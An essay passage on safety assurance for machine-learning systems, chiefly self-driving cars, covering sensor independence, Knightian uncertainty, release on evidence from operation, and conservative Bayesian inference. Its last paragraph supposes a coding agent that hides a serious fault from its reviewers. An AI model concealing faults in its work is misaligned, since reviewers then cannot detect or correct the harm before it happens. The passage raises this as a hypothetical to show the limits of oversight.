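Staged release limits how much harm an unknown condition can do before someone notices it. If such a condition causes one collision per million kilometres and each car drives 50,000 kilometres a year, ten thousand cars would have about 500 collisions in the first year, while a ten-car pilot would average one every two years. But the pilot would have a 61% chance of finishing its first year without a collision, so a year without one is poor evidence for expanding the fleet a thousandfold.

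Independent sensors could support a stronger safety argument, but their independence is itself an assertion. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in 0.25% of encounters. But suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses half of all pedestrians, and each misses about 2.6% otherwise. Each still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same person in about 1.3% of encounters, more than five times the rate under independence.

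The team can test for this by counting joint misses. To show at 95% confidence that they occur in at most 0.25% of encounters, it needs about 1,200 encounters without one, as many as it would need to show the same for a single sensor. Assuming independence reduces testing only if the team can justify the assumption in another way, for example because the two sensors rely on different physical effects and share no software or training data. In the Tempe crash, the sensors did detect the woman, but the software that used their combined results failed, so another sensor feeding the same software might not have helped.

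No joint test exists for conditions that nobody has listed. The gap has changed from "an unlisted condition may defeat the camera" to "an unlisted condition may defeat both sensors". The new gap is probably smaller, because fewer conditions can defeat two different sensors than one. But the team cannot say how much smaller, and multiplying the two miss rates in the safety case gives a figure that no measurement supports.

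### Whether some systems are beyond assurance

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concludes from gaps like these that assurance should turn release decisions into decisions under risk. Burton and Herd take the term from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where they do not.

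Developers could judge a gap they have named if they understand the system well enough to work out how it will respond to a new condition once somebody finds it. They could also do so if the task is simple and well specified, because tests can then cover most of what matters even for an opaque system. When environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, developers have neither option, and Burton and Herd considered a convincing safety argument inconceivable in this case with the methods of 2023. They add that, before release, developers may be able to argue only qualitatively that no unknown unknowns remain in the definition of the input space. Measurements such as accident rates are available only later and provide indirect evidence.

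The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about one type of argument, and Burton and Herd do not define how much uncertainty counts as "high". They propose applying their framework to tasks of varying complexity to find out. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* suggests treating each dimension as a continuum and asking how much safety developers can achieve at each point. That suits the evidence better than a sharp line between systems that can and cannot be assured.

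A developer can also change the system. If a simple, well-understood brake controller limits what the neural network can do, the vehicle as a whole may no longer count as highly uncertain. Burton and Herd similarly propose starting with a restricted environment and task. They cite an earlier project that produced a convincing safety case for a simple learned function, partly because it used a type of model whose properties the developers could establish with high certainty. This reply is strong for a shuttle on a fenced site, but the conclusion still holds for a car that has to drive anywhere.

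Koopman and Wagner's answer is to learn from operation. They accept that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty, but that the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Even a strong test programme would not solve this problem. Their example combines 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded data and 10 million miles of road tests, and still leaves doubt about rare events and the simulator.

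Koopman and Wagner would release a car when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, even though the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes. They require the developer to have done as much validation as is practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, built a strong safety culture, and committed to investigating incidents in operation, including near misses. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can find and correct their causes before many people are hurt. Koopman and Wagner reject setting low initial standards and relying on later updates to fix the faults.

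*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason to value ordinary driving. It cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Tests designed to find strange scenarios may uncover many such faults, but correcting them hardly improves safety. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first.

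Zhao and colleagues also describe conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine earlier evidence with operating experience. The team states only what it can defend about the failure rate, and the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with that statement. Suppose the team is 90% confident before release that the detector fails in at most 0.01% of encounters, and wants 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.1%. It then needs about 830 encounters without a failure. With only 50% initial confidence, it needs about 3,300. The lower requirement therefore depends on the initial judgement, which is the hardest part to justify for a new and opaque system. As with the mileage test, the result holds only while the car and the roads stay the same.

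Burton and Herd also want assurance to continue during operation, so the dispute is mainly about what justifies release. Koopman and Wagner have not shown how to make a convincing argument for low risk in the hardest case. They propose releasing the car on the weaker claim that low risk is a reasonable expectation and that the developer will detect and correct mistakes quickly. Whether this is enough depends partly on facts, such as how often near misses precede crashes, and partly on whether pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment should bear the risk while the developer learns.

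Nobody writes a safety case for an 18-year-old who passes a short driving test. Koopman and Wagner argue that the test works for people because examiners can rely on long experience of human abilities and development, along with a minimum age, supervised practice and compulsory insurance. No comparable experience shows that a machine that passes the same test will cope with an unfamiliar situation.

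Learning from operation is harder to defend for general-purpose models. When a car brakes late, a second sensor can record the near miss. But when a coding agent hides a serious fault, its reviewers may see nothing they recognise as a warning, and the first clear evidence could be the harm itself.
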